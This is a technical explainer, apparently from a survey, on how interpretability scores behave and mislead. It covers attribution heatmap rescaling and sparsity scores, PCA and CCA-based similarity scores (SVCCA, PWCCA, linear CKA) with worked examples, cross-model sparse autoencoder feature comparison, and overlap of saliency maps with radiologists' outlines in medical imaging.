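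Researchers therefore rescale heatmaps before comparing them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and then applies min-max scaling, which maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. Pixel values of −3, 1 and 2, for example, become 1, 0 and 0.5. The signs are gone, and the second pixel, which supported the class, now looks irrelevant. The original values add up to 0, so the output was the same as at the baseline, but nobody could recover this from the rescaled map. *AttributionLab* keeps the signs by dividing positive values by the largest positive value and negative values by the absolute value of the most negative one. This turns 10 and −0.1 into 1 and −1.

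These steps can change the result of an experiment. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones hardly changed its integrated gradients heatmaps, which suggested that the heatmaps did not depend on what the network had learned. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on images of handwritten digits. About 80% of the pixels were black and had a value of zero in both heatmaps, which kept the rank correlation of the absolute values high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4, and they attribute this remaining correlation to the pixel brightness that the method multiplies into both heatmaps. The sum of the values also approached zero as they randomised the weights, a change that min-max scaling hides.

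Even the order of the values may differ from one model to another. When two features contain almost the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. A ranking that puts one feature above the other must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this argument.

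### Scores computed from the values alone

Some scores use only the list of values, on the reasoning that people can follow an explanation more easily if it concentrates on a few features. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) first converts each value ai into its share of the total size, and then defines complexity as the entropy of the shares:

Pi = |ai| / (sum of all |aj|), and complexity = −(sum of Pi ln Pi).

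The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution, and ln d when d features have equal amounts. For attribution values of 2 and 1, it is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two features.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measures sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It equals the average difference between two absolute values drawn at random, divided by twice the mean absolute value. It is 0 when all the absolute values are equal and approaches 1 when only one of many features has a nonzero value. For the values 2 and 1, it is 0.17. A simpler score is the proportion of features whose rescaled value exceeds a threshold. *DocXEval* (2026) uses this score alongside entropy for models that read documents.

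Effective complexity sounds similar but requires running the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes it as the smallest number of important features that can be kept in place with the model's expected loss still within a set tolerance. Unlike entropy or the Gini index, this score can be worse because an explanation highlights the wrong features.

Changing the baseline in the worked example from (0, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the entropy from 0.64 to 0 and raises the Gini index from 0.17 to 0.5, the highest possible for two features. This makes the explanation as simple as possible but no more accurate. A concentrated explanation can also be wrong. Suppose a model adds up ten inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline is all zeros. The correct value for each input is 1, which gives an entropy of 2.30. An explanation that assigns 10 to the first input and 0 to the others has an entropy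 of 0, and its values add up to the correct total, but removing the first input lowers the output by only 1.

*GANMEX* (2020) may contain a real case. It proposes using a generated image of another class as the baseline and compares this with other baselines, including all zeros. Integrated gradients with the zero baseline had a Gini index comparable to those of the best methods, but *GANMEX* explains this partly by the method wrongly hiding some key features.

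Entropy and the Gini index also ignore where the values are, so shuffling a heatmap's pixels leaves both scores unchanged. *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (Mesgari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that does use position. It is calculated from the fifth of the pixels with the largest absolute values, and is higher when those pixels lie in a small area and a short network of lines can connect them. On 250 photographs, with the standard image classifier ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 265 and integrated gradients 116. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are compact largely because they are enlarged from a coarse grid, which can also lower their overlap with small lesions. Another method scored higher on ResNet because an artefact of the network's design gathered the method's values into clusters. Mesgari and colleagues present the score as a measure of legibility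 only, unrelated to whether the heatmap is correct.

### What the values can't guarantee

Even a complete set of values, on a known scale and with a sensible baseline, may not support the conclusions people draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that conclusions drawn from complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing. The proof assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The result applies to common questions, such as how the output responds to a small change in a feature, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

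Two functions of a single input can have the same attribution value but respond differently when the input increases. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) rise twice as fast, to 1.5 at x = 0.75, and then fall at the same rate. Both are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method assigns x a value of 1 for both. If x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g drops to 0.8. Someone who has only the attribution value must give the same answer for both functions when asked whether this increase would raise the output, and will be wrong about one of them. Randomizing the answer doesn't help, because the chance of answering "yes" is still the same for both functions, and "yes" is correct only for f.

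A model with more inputs can still be a sum of separate functions, one for each input. In that case, the axioms force each input's attribution value to equal the change in its function between the baseline and the input being explained. The function's shape elsewhere doesn't affect the value.

The theorem is about what the values guarantee across a class of models, and a particular trained network may never bend as g does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that whether an explanation is informative depends on the class of models. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the model's prediction alone would allow. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative about trees whose depth has a known limit. Gradients would distinguish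 f from g, and gradient times input is not complete, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover it. But gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a tiny change to the function near the input can give the gradient any value there. They become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the gradient can change. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. The proofs cover tabular data, and the standard is low, since an informative explanation may still rule out too little to be useful.

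A user with a definite question can often avoid the problem by testing the model directly. Running it once at x = 1.1 is enough to tell f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and find that repeated model evaluations can outperform complex attribution methods once the task is clear. In lending, many companies give rejected applicants a list of the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, and Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues show that this can work against the applicants it is supposed to help. A lender could instead enter a higher income or a smaller debt into the model, within what the applicant could achieve, and check whether the decision changes.

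Direct tests cover only the changes someone thinks to try, and an image has too many combinations of pixels to try them all. Attribution values can help choose which ones to test. Günther and colleagues also accept them as a heuristic for exploring data and debugging. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to help choose one such test, swapping the laterality markers on chest X-rays.

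## What PCA and CCA components measure

PCA and CCA work on a table of activations, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. Neither uses the model's output, so a component can account for nearly all the activity in a layer and have no effect on what the model does.

### PCA step by step

Let X be the table for n examples and p neurons. PCA takes four steps:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting each neuron's average from its column.
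2. Compute the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX / (n − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries show how pairs of neurons vary together.
3. Decompose C into eigenvectors, the directions that C stretches without turning. These are the principal components, and they are at right angles to each other. Each one has an eigenvalue λ, which is the variance of the activations along that direction.
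4. Sort the components from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and read off the explained variance of component i as λi / (λ1 + … + λp).

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 100 and 1, and the model's output equals the activation of the second. Their covariance matrix is diagonal, so the principal components are the neurons themselves. The first component explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance but is uncorrelated with the output, which the second component determines.

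The result also depends on the scale of each neuron. If we divide the first neuron's activations by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function. But the first neuron's variance is now 0.01, so the second neuron becomes the leading component and explains 1/1.01 = 99% of the variance.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of a string of bits. The easy feature was a linear function of the bits, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new examples, using a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for each. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. The leading principal components grouped the examples by the easy feature and barely reflected the hard one.

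These percentages come from an experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which defines the variance a feature explains as the R² of a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value. They are not PCA eigenvalue shares, since the regression requires a known feature and PCA finds directions without one.

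Lampinen and colleagues trace much of the gap in variance between easy and hard features to two causes. Networks give more variance to features they learn early, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a nonlinear feature in several different ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features that are common in the training data get more variance too. A component's explained variance therefore partly reflects how training went, and is a poor guide to how much the output depends on the component.

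### How many components for 95%?

Researchers often report how many components they need to reach a chosen share of the variance, as Lu and colleagues did with 70% in their study of personas. If k components explain 95%, then the activations can be rebuilt from only those k numbers per example, with a squared error of 5% of the total variance. The count is useful for compression, and it shows how evenly the variance is spread. Reaching 95% takes 95 components in a layer with 100 directions of equal variance, but only one in the two-neuron layer above.

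The number of components PCA needs can differ from the number of features the layer represents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier findings that several language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. If a layer represented only the month, with the months evenly spaced around a circle, PCA would need two components for this one feature. Both components would have the same variance, so any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would work equally well, and a label for either axis alone would be arbitrary.

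The number of PCA components can also be too low a count of a network's features. Many researchers think that networks use superposition, encoding more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. PCA finds at most as many components as there are neurons, so it would undercount these features. The number of examples also limits the count, because n examples have at most n − 1 components with any variance after centring. With 50 examples, PCA gives at most 49 such components, however large the layer is.

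The number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance can also differ from the number the model needs. In the two-neuron layer, one component is enough to explain 95%, but a model that kept only that component would lose its output entirely.

### CCA and its list of correlations

CCA, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, takes two tables, X and Y, with the same n examples in their rows. They may have different numbers of neurons, p1 and p2. The first canonical correlation is the highest that any weighted combinations of their neurons, Xw and Yv, can reach:

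ρ1 = the maximum of corr(Xw, Yv) over all lists of weights w and v.

Doubling all the weights leaves a correlation unchanged, so the usual formulation, as in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), also limits the variance of each combination to 1. CCA then finds the next best pair, requiring each new combination to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same table, and stops when there are as many pairs as the smaller table has neurons. The correlations of these pairs are the canonical correlations, ρ1 ≥ ρ2 ≥ …, each between 0 and 1.

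*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) describes how to compute the list. The method first whitens each table, rotating and rescaling it until every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the covariances between the whitened tables then gives the matching directions and their correlations. Whitening removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank its components, so both neurons in the two-neuron layer would count equally.

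Researchers usually average the correlations or their squares to get a single score, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). The average doesn't show how the correlations are distributed. For example, a mean of 0.5 could come from two layers that match perfectly in half their directions and not at all in the rest, or from layers that match moderately in every direction.

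### SVCCA, PWCCA and linear CKA

A plain average weights every direction equally, even one that is almost pure noise. Three popular scores address this by taking variance into account.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, apply an SVD to each centred table first, which finds the same directions as PCA. They keep enough leading directions to explain 99% of the variance, run CCA on those, and average the results:

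SVCCA = (ρ1 + … + ρk) / k,

where k is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept. They illustrate the need for the SVD with three sets of neurons. Set A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives the same list for A and B as for A and C, with 50 perfect correlations. If the noise in B has low variance, the SVD removes it and leaves 50 directions for B and 200 for C. The averages are still both 1, however, because A limits k to 50. To see the difference, a reader needs to know how many directions the SVD kept, as well as the score.

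The threshold also needs a precise definition, because it can apply to variance or to singular values. In the two-neuron layer, the first neuron explains 99.01% of the variance, so a 99% variance threshold drops the second neuron, which determines the output. Raghu and colleagues describe the threshold as a share of variance in their main text, but the formula in their appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. By that formula, the first neuron's share is 10/11, or about 91%, so a 99% threshold keeps both neurons.

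Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps all the directions but weights them by how much of the original activity they account for:

PWCCA = (sum of αi ρi) / (sum of αi), with αi = sum over j of |⟨hi, xj⟩|.

Here hi is the i-th canonical combination in X, scaled to unit length, xj is the column of activations for neuron j, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Morcos and colleagues compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training, and found that many canonical correlations kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They concluded that those directions were probably noise. They also ran a simulation with 200 neurons, in which they varied the number of dimensions that two representations shared and filled the rest with noise. When few dimensions were shared, the plain average greatly underestimated the shared structure,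 SVCCA did better, and PWCCA was the most stable. But they made the noise weaker than the signal, which is when weighting by size helps. They argue that noise is also weaker than signal in real networks.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) does without canonical directions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it for centred tables as

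CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator adds up the squared covariance of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y. The same number results from computing how similar each pair of examples is in X, doing the same in Y, and comparing the two sets of similarities.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CCA and CKA in terms of principal components, which shows how closely related they are. Let ui be the values of X's i-th component over the examples, scaled to unit length, with variance λi, and let vj and μj be the same for Y. Then

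mean squared CCA = (1/p1) × sum over i, j of ⟨ui, vj⟩²

CKA = (sum over i, j of λi μj ⟨ui, vj⟩²) / (√(sum of λi²) · √(sum of μj²)),

where X is the table with fewer neurons. Both scores compare every component of X with every component of Y. CCA weights all the comparisons equally, and CKA weights each by the product of the two variances.

The two-neuron layer shows how much this matters. Its activations are 10a and b, where a and b are independent signals with variance 1, and the output equals b. The table compares this layer with three others, assuming plenty of examples, and uses a third signal, c, which is independent of a and b.

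| Second layer | Mean CCA | SVCCA (99% of variance) | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and 10b | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 10a and c | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10c and b | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The layer in the top row contains both signals at different scales, and its scores range from 0 to 1. The layer in the middle row contains no information about b, so nobody could compute the output from it, yet its SVCCA and CKA scores both round to 1.00. The layer in the bottom row contains b at the original scale, but its CKA score is almost zero. Mean CCA is the same for the middle and bottom layers because it doesn't depend on which signal is shared.

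PWCCA takes its weights from one of the two tables, so its score can also change when you swap the tables. If the second layer contains a and 10c, the score is 0.91 with weights from the first layer and 0.09 with weights from the second.

### What each score ignores

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear change to either table, such as rotating the activations, stretching some directions more than others or mixing the neurons together. Linear CKA stays the same only under rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale. SVCCA stays the same under an invertible linear change only if the SVD still keeps the same set of directions. PWCCA can change even under a rotation, because its weights are sums of absolute values taken neuron by neuron. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring those values and the correlations turns PWCCA into the R² of an ordinary linear regression.

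Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* that choosing a score means choosing which differences to ignore. CCA ignores invertible linear transformations of the activations. The argument for this is that the next layer of a network begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights, so if the activations are transformed by an invertible matrix A and the weights are multiplied by the inverse of A, the output stays the same. CCA is the natural choice for testing whether two layers contain the same linearly accessible information, regardless of its scale.

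Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale is informative too. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along directions of high variance, so an arbitrary linear change to the activations would alter what the network learns next. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar leading components, which would be unlikely if scale were meaningless. CKA is useful for testing whether two layers arrange the examples in the same way, with similar examples close together and different ones far apart. It also matched the layers of separately trained convolutional networks far better than CCA did.

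Lampinen and colleagues' results show how weighting by variance can mislead. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which, like CKA, compares the similarities between pairs of examples. A network that had learned both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. This is an example, in trained networks, of the case in the middle row of the table. Using RSA to judge whether two of these networks compute the same thing would have given the wrong answer.

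Superposition can lower both linear CKA and CCA scores even when two networks encode the same features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) considers two networks that encode the same features in fewer neurons, using different random mixtures. With m neurons and many more features, the expected linear CKA is roughly m divided by the number of features. For 100 neurons and 1,000 features, it is about 0.09. CCA also gives a low score, with an expected mean squared canonical correlation of 0.1, because each layer keeps a different 100-dimensional summary of the features and no linear transformation turns one into the other.

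In simulations by Liu and colleagues, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could have a higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, if the latter packed their features more tightly. They acknowledge that independent random mixtures are a worst case, since networks with similar architectures and training may mix features in similar ways. Even so, a low CKA is only weak evidence that two networks represent different things.

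### Perfect correlations from noise

CCA needs many more examples than neurons for a geometric reason. We can treat each neuron as a list of its activations on the n examples. After centring, the numbers in each list add up to zero, so every list lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If no neuron is a linear combination of the others in its own set, the p1 neurons of X span a subspace with p1 dimensions, and the p2 neurons of Y span one with p2.

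Two subspaces that are too large to fit side by side must overlap. Two planes through the same point in ordinary space, for example, always share at least a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. By the same rule, the subspaces of X and Y share at least

p1 + p2 − (n − 1)

dimensions whenever this number is positive. Any list of numbers in the overlap is a combination of neurons from X and also a combination of neurons from Y. The two combinations are identical, so their correlation is exactly 1.

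With 60 neurons in each layer and 100 examples, at least 60 + 60 − 99 = 21 of the 60 canonical correlations equal 1, even if both tables contain only random noise. The average correlation is therefore at least 0.35. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) gives the count as p1 + p2 − n, where p1 and p2 are the numbers of neurons in the two layers and n is the number of examples. This formula gives 20 here instead of 21 because the paper does not subtract the sample means. If either layer has at least n − 1 independent neurons, every canonical correlation is 1.

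Averaging the CCA correlations differently can't fix this. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unchanged by all invertible linear transformations gives the same value to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as examples. Many convolutional layers have that many neurons.

Collecting enough examples to avoid perfect correlations still leaves a large bias. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, give a formula for the largest squared correlation to expect between two large tables of independent noise. If both have p neurons, it simplifies to

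largest ρ² ≈ 4 (p/n)(1 − p/n).

The largest correlation is about 0.6 with ten examples per neuron, about 0.2 with 100, and about 0.1 with 400. Song and colleagues simulated two 20-dimensional datasets with three real correlations and 200 samples. The other 17 correlations should have been zero, but they were so large that you couldn't tell from a plot how many were real.

The directions CCA finds are unreliable as well. Bykhovskaya and Gorin work through a case with 1,000 variables in one table, 1,500 in the other, 8,000 samples and a single true correlation of 0.70. By their formulas, CCA would estimate the correlation at about 0.81, and the combinations of variables it found would be 25 and 28 degrees away from the true ones. Anyone who named a canonical component after what it represents would therefore be describing only an approximation of the true combination.

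Linear CKA does not force any correlations to be perfect, but small samples inflate it too. For two tables of independent noise, each with n examples and p equally variable neurons, its expected value is roughly p / (n + p). With 60 neurons, that gives 0.38 for 100 examples and 0.09 for 600.

Running PCA before CCA, as SVCCA does, reduces the number of dimensions and therefore the bias, but it is hard to know how many components to keep. Song and colleagues simulated two 20-dimensional datasets with 30 samples each. The datasets shared three signals, and each also had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping five components gave about the right correlations. Keeping fewer made the correlations too low, because PCA discarded shared signals that were weaker than the unshared ones. The correlations were too high when more than five were kept, and Song and colleagues prove that adding components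 never lowers any of the estimates. They doubt common rules such as keeping 70% of the variance, which work only in particular cases.

### Comparing features across language models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit, or feature, tends to respond to a narrower range of content than a neuron. It also has a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations when active. The method is meant to undo superposition. Liu and colleagues found that comparing the recovered features reveals much of the similarity that is obscured in raw activations.

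Lan and colleagues use SVCCA to compare such features across language models. They run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlates most strongly with its own. They drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and keep only pairs that share at least one keyword among the five tokens that activate them most. They then put the decoder vectors in two tables, one for each model, with paired features in the same row, and compute SVCCA. The rows are therefore pairs of features, whereas SVCCA is usually applied with examples as rows. Pairing uses the features' activity and scoring uses their decoder vectors, so the pairing does not guarantee a high score.

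*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models, the second about four times the size of the first. The highest score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Other pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71, and early layers scored about 0.35. When the features were paired at random, the average score was between 0.005 and 0.034. This baseline also checks for the small-sample problem. Shuffling the rows doesn't change the number of rows or columns, so if the 0.73 came from too few rows, the shuffled score would be high too.

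The result supports the claim that, among the features that the procedure could match, the directions in one model have a strong linear relation to the directions of their partners in the other. It doesn't show that the two models have mostly the same features, because the filters removed pairs that matched badly, and Lan and colleagues report that filtering raised their scores significantly. They also don't claim that the features are the true units of the models' computation.

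The relation may also be looser than a shared geometry. Lan and colleagues chose SVCCA and RSA because both ignore rotations, but SVCCA also ignores stretching and mixing within the directions it keeps. RSA compares the distances between features, so it is closer to a test of whether the features have the same arrangement. Its score for the two Gemma models was only 0.22, which is weaker evidence than the SVCCA result, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

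Son and colleagues suggest that researchers could build interpretability tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one. SVCCA can't show that the tools would work unchanged, because it allows a different linear transformation of each model's directions before comparing them. A direct test would be to fit a linear map between the models on some of the matched features, use it to convert a direction for a new concept from the smaller model to the larger one, and check whether adding the converted direction changes the larger model's output in the expected way.

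## Overlap with what experts mark

PCA and CCA scores use only the network's activations, but an overlap score needs a reference from outside the network. In medical imaging, doctors usually provide this reference by outlining the signs of disease on each image. A heatmap that matches the outline is plausible, but it may not faithfully reflect how the model made its prediction.

### Chest X-rays and a radiologist benchmark

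CheXlocalize, a chest X-ray benchmark published in 2022, tested heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings separately, so that the heatmaps could be compared with how closely one group of experts matches another. CheXlocalize measured IoU, mostly with Otsu thresholds, and the hit rate, which is the pointing game score. For the hit rate, the radiologists each marked the single most representative point.

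Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average IoU over the ten findings was 24% lower than the radiologists', and its average hit rate was 29% lower. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings. On one of them, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its IoU was more than twice theirs, probably because radiologists disagree so much about where consolidation ends. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

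The heatmaps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Small targets lower anyone's IoU, but the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists also widened, so the effect of size on IoU doesn't fully explain the result. Grad-CAM often produced one large blob where there were several separate areas of disease. Accurate classification did not guarantee accurate heatmaps. The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. The evaluation excluded images on which the classifier had missed the finding, so missed diagnoses can't account for these low scores.

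Later studies apply the benchmark to newer models. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses its outlines and radiologist scores to judge how well multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, locate disease. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on X-rays from another hospital and tested Grad-CAM on 520 CheXlocalize findings. The hit rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, against 0.888 for the radiologists. The hit rate also varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's heatmaps peaked inside the reference box for 96% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but for 5% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lungs) at two hospitals in Hanoi.

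### Moving the box

Enlarged hearts are easy to hit because the heart is in roughly the same place on every X-ray. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a localisation score comes from such regularities. Qiu drew a box around the bright part of each heatmap, then placed boxes of the same size at a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. Qiu then tested whether the original box scored higher than the best of these three controls for each finding.

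Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, beat the controls on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. Three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings, so the test is difficult but passable. For enlarged hearts, a control box succeeded on every image, and leaving out that finding lowered the average accuracy of class activation mapping from 49% to 42%. A method can therefore have a respectable average even if its heatmaps locate many of the findings no better than a box in a standard position.

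Qiu also found that the boxes were too large. The median box from class activation mapping had 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's box. Even if the larger box contains the smaller one, IoU can't exceed 1/5.92, or 0.17. For Grad-CAM, with a median ratio of 2.80, the limit is 0.36. So a typical heatmap from either method would fail a test that requires an IoU of 0.5, wherever it was centred.

### Thresholds in medical papers

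Medical papers choose their thresholds in different ways. *BrainFusionNet* (Chidambaram and Venugopal, 2026) kept every pixel above 40% of the heatmap's maximum and reported a mean Dice of 0.82 against outlines of brain tumours. *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides* (Koparir, Tarakci Gencer and Sengur, 2026) kept the top 20% of pixels and reported 0.24 against outlines of tissue folds on microscope slides.

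The two rules can give very different scores for the same heatmap. Suppose a round bright spot covers 20% of an image and fades evenly from its centre to zero at its edge. The values above 40% of the maximum form an inner circle with 60% of the spot's radius, so it covers 36% of the spot's area and 7.2% of the image. If the lesion is exactly that circle, the first rule gives a Dice of 1. The second rule highlights the whole spot, so Dice is 2 × 7.2 / (7.2 + 20) = 0.53.

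The targets were different too. Chidambaram and Venugopal counted the swelling around a tumour as part of it, and left out slices in which the tumour filled less than 1% of the image. Folds can be narrow, and if a fold covers 5% of an image, a mask of the top 20% of pixels can't have a Dice above 0.40. We therefore can't tell which classifier has the better heatmaps by comparing 0.82 with 0.24.

The 0.82 may also be based on very little data. Chidambaram and Venugopal describe it as the mean over 400 slices, but they also list five scores for each of four example slices. For four of those five scores, including IoU, the reported mean equals the average of the four examples to the last digit. Koparir and colleagues used 29 images.

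Other papers choose the threshold that gives the best score. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) tried a range of percentiles on each brain scan and kept the one with the highest Dice against the tumour outline. The chosen percentile ranged from 71 to 96. The mean Dice was still only 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for a variant, Grad-CAM++, and these scores are upper limits for the percentiles tried.

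Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues tuned even more settings in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026). They trained a network to tell normal from abnormal electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads. They transferred the network's attribution values to CineECG, a display that shows the same activity as a path through a three-dimensional heart. Experts marked the important segments in 20 cases. Dobiczek and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, four attribution methods and three ways of handling negative values, and kept the settings with the highest Dice on those same 20 cases. The mean Dice was 0.56 for CineECG and 0.47 for the ordinary ECG. They calculated confidence intervals only after choosing the settings, so the intervals don't account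 for how much that choice raised the scores.

These scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. Dobiczek and colleagues note that an optimal threshold close to zero amounts to marking the whole signal. If the experts had marked 39% of each signal, marking all of it would give a Dice of 0.56. The chance level seems to have been high. On the ordinary ECG, the values from LIME and a version of SHAP had almost no rank correlation with the experts' marks (about 0.01 or less), yet one of the two methods still had a Dice of 0.42. The experts also annotated the ECG and the three-dimensional display separately, so the 0.56 and the 0.47 were measured against different references.

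Dice was higher when the network's prediction differed from the diagnosis (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this to mean that the heatmap can locate the disease even when the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong, which would make it useful for debugging. But if the network was wrong because it relied on the wrong segments, a faithful heatmap should match the experts' markings less well. With only 20 cases and overlapping confidence intervals, the difference may also be due to chance.

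A fixed threshold avoids tuning, but its value can change which method scores higher. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that, on one test set with a threshold of 0.5, its new method had a mean IoU of 33.3%, compared with 28.5% for Grad-CAM. With a threshold of 0.7, Grad-CAM scored higher, at 26.2% compared with 20.8%, because the new method's compact heatmaps shrank to a small area around the peak.

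*Focal Cortical Dysplasia Type II Detection Using Cross Modality Transfer Learning* (2025), a study of brain malformations on MRI scans, scores heatmaps without a threshold. It takes the mean heatmap value inside the radiologist's outline, subtracts the mean outside, and divides by the standard deviation outside. Multiplying the whole heatmap by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. The score can be high for a heatmap that highlights only part of the lesion.

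### Training for consistent heatmaps

Researchers can also raise overlap by changing how they train the classifier. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also makes the heatmaps more faithful. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They repeated the experiment on five splits of the data, keeping each patient's slices together.

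One version of the network had ordinary training. The other also used Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which assumes that flipping or cropping an image should change its heatmap in the same way. CGC applies the flip or crop to the original image's heatmap and compares the result with the heatmap of the altered image. Training favours heatmaps that match each other in this comparison and differ from those of other images. It doesn't use the tumour outlines, so a rise in overlap would not simply come from the network learning to copy them.

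Akter and colleagues used two measures of overlap, the pointing game and relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of the heatmap's total that lies on the tumour. They measured faithfulness with three perturbation tests that follow the heatmap's ranking. Insertion restores pixels, deletion removes pixels, and the third test removes whole regions.

| Score | Ordinary training | With CGC | Better if |
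|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both overlap scores rose clearly. Of the perturbation tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. The experiment shows that overlap can rise a lot without any consistent gain on tests of what the network relies on. However, the changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the usual variation between the five splits, and all the networks used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't prove that faithfulness stayed constant.

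The most striking results were for pituitary tumours, which both versions classified with about 94% to 95% accuracy. Only 3.2% of the heatmap's total lay on the tumour with ordinary training, and 5.1% with CGC. The brightest pixel was on the tumour in 7% of images with ordinary training and 13% with CGC. The tumours' size may partly explain the low mass accuracy, because even a flat heatmap puts little of its total on a small tumour.

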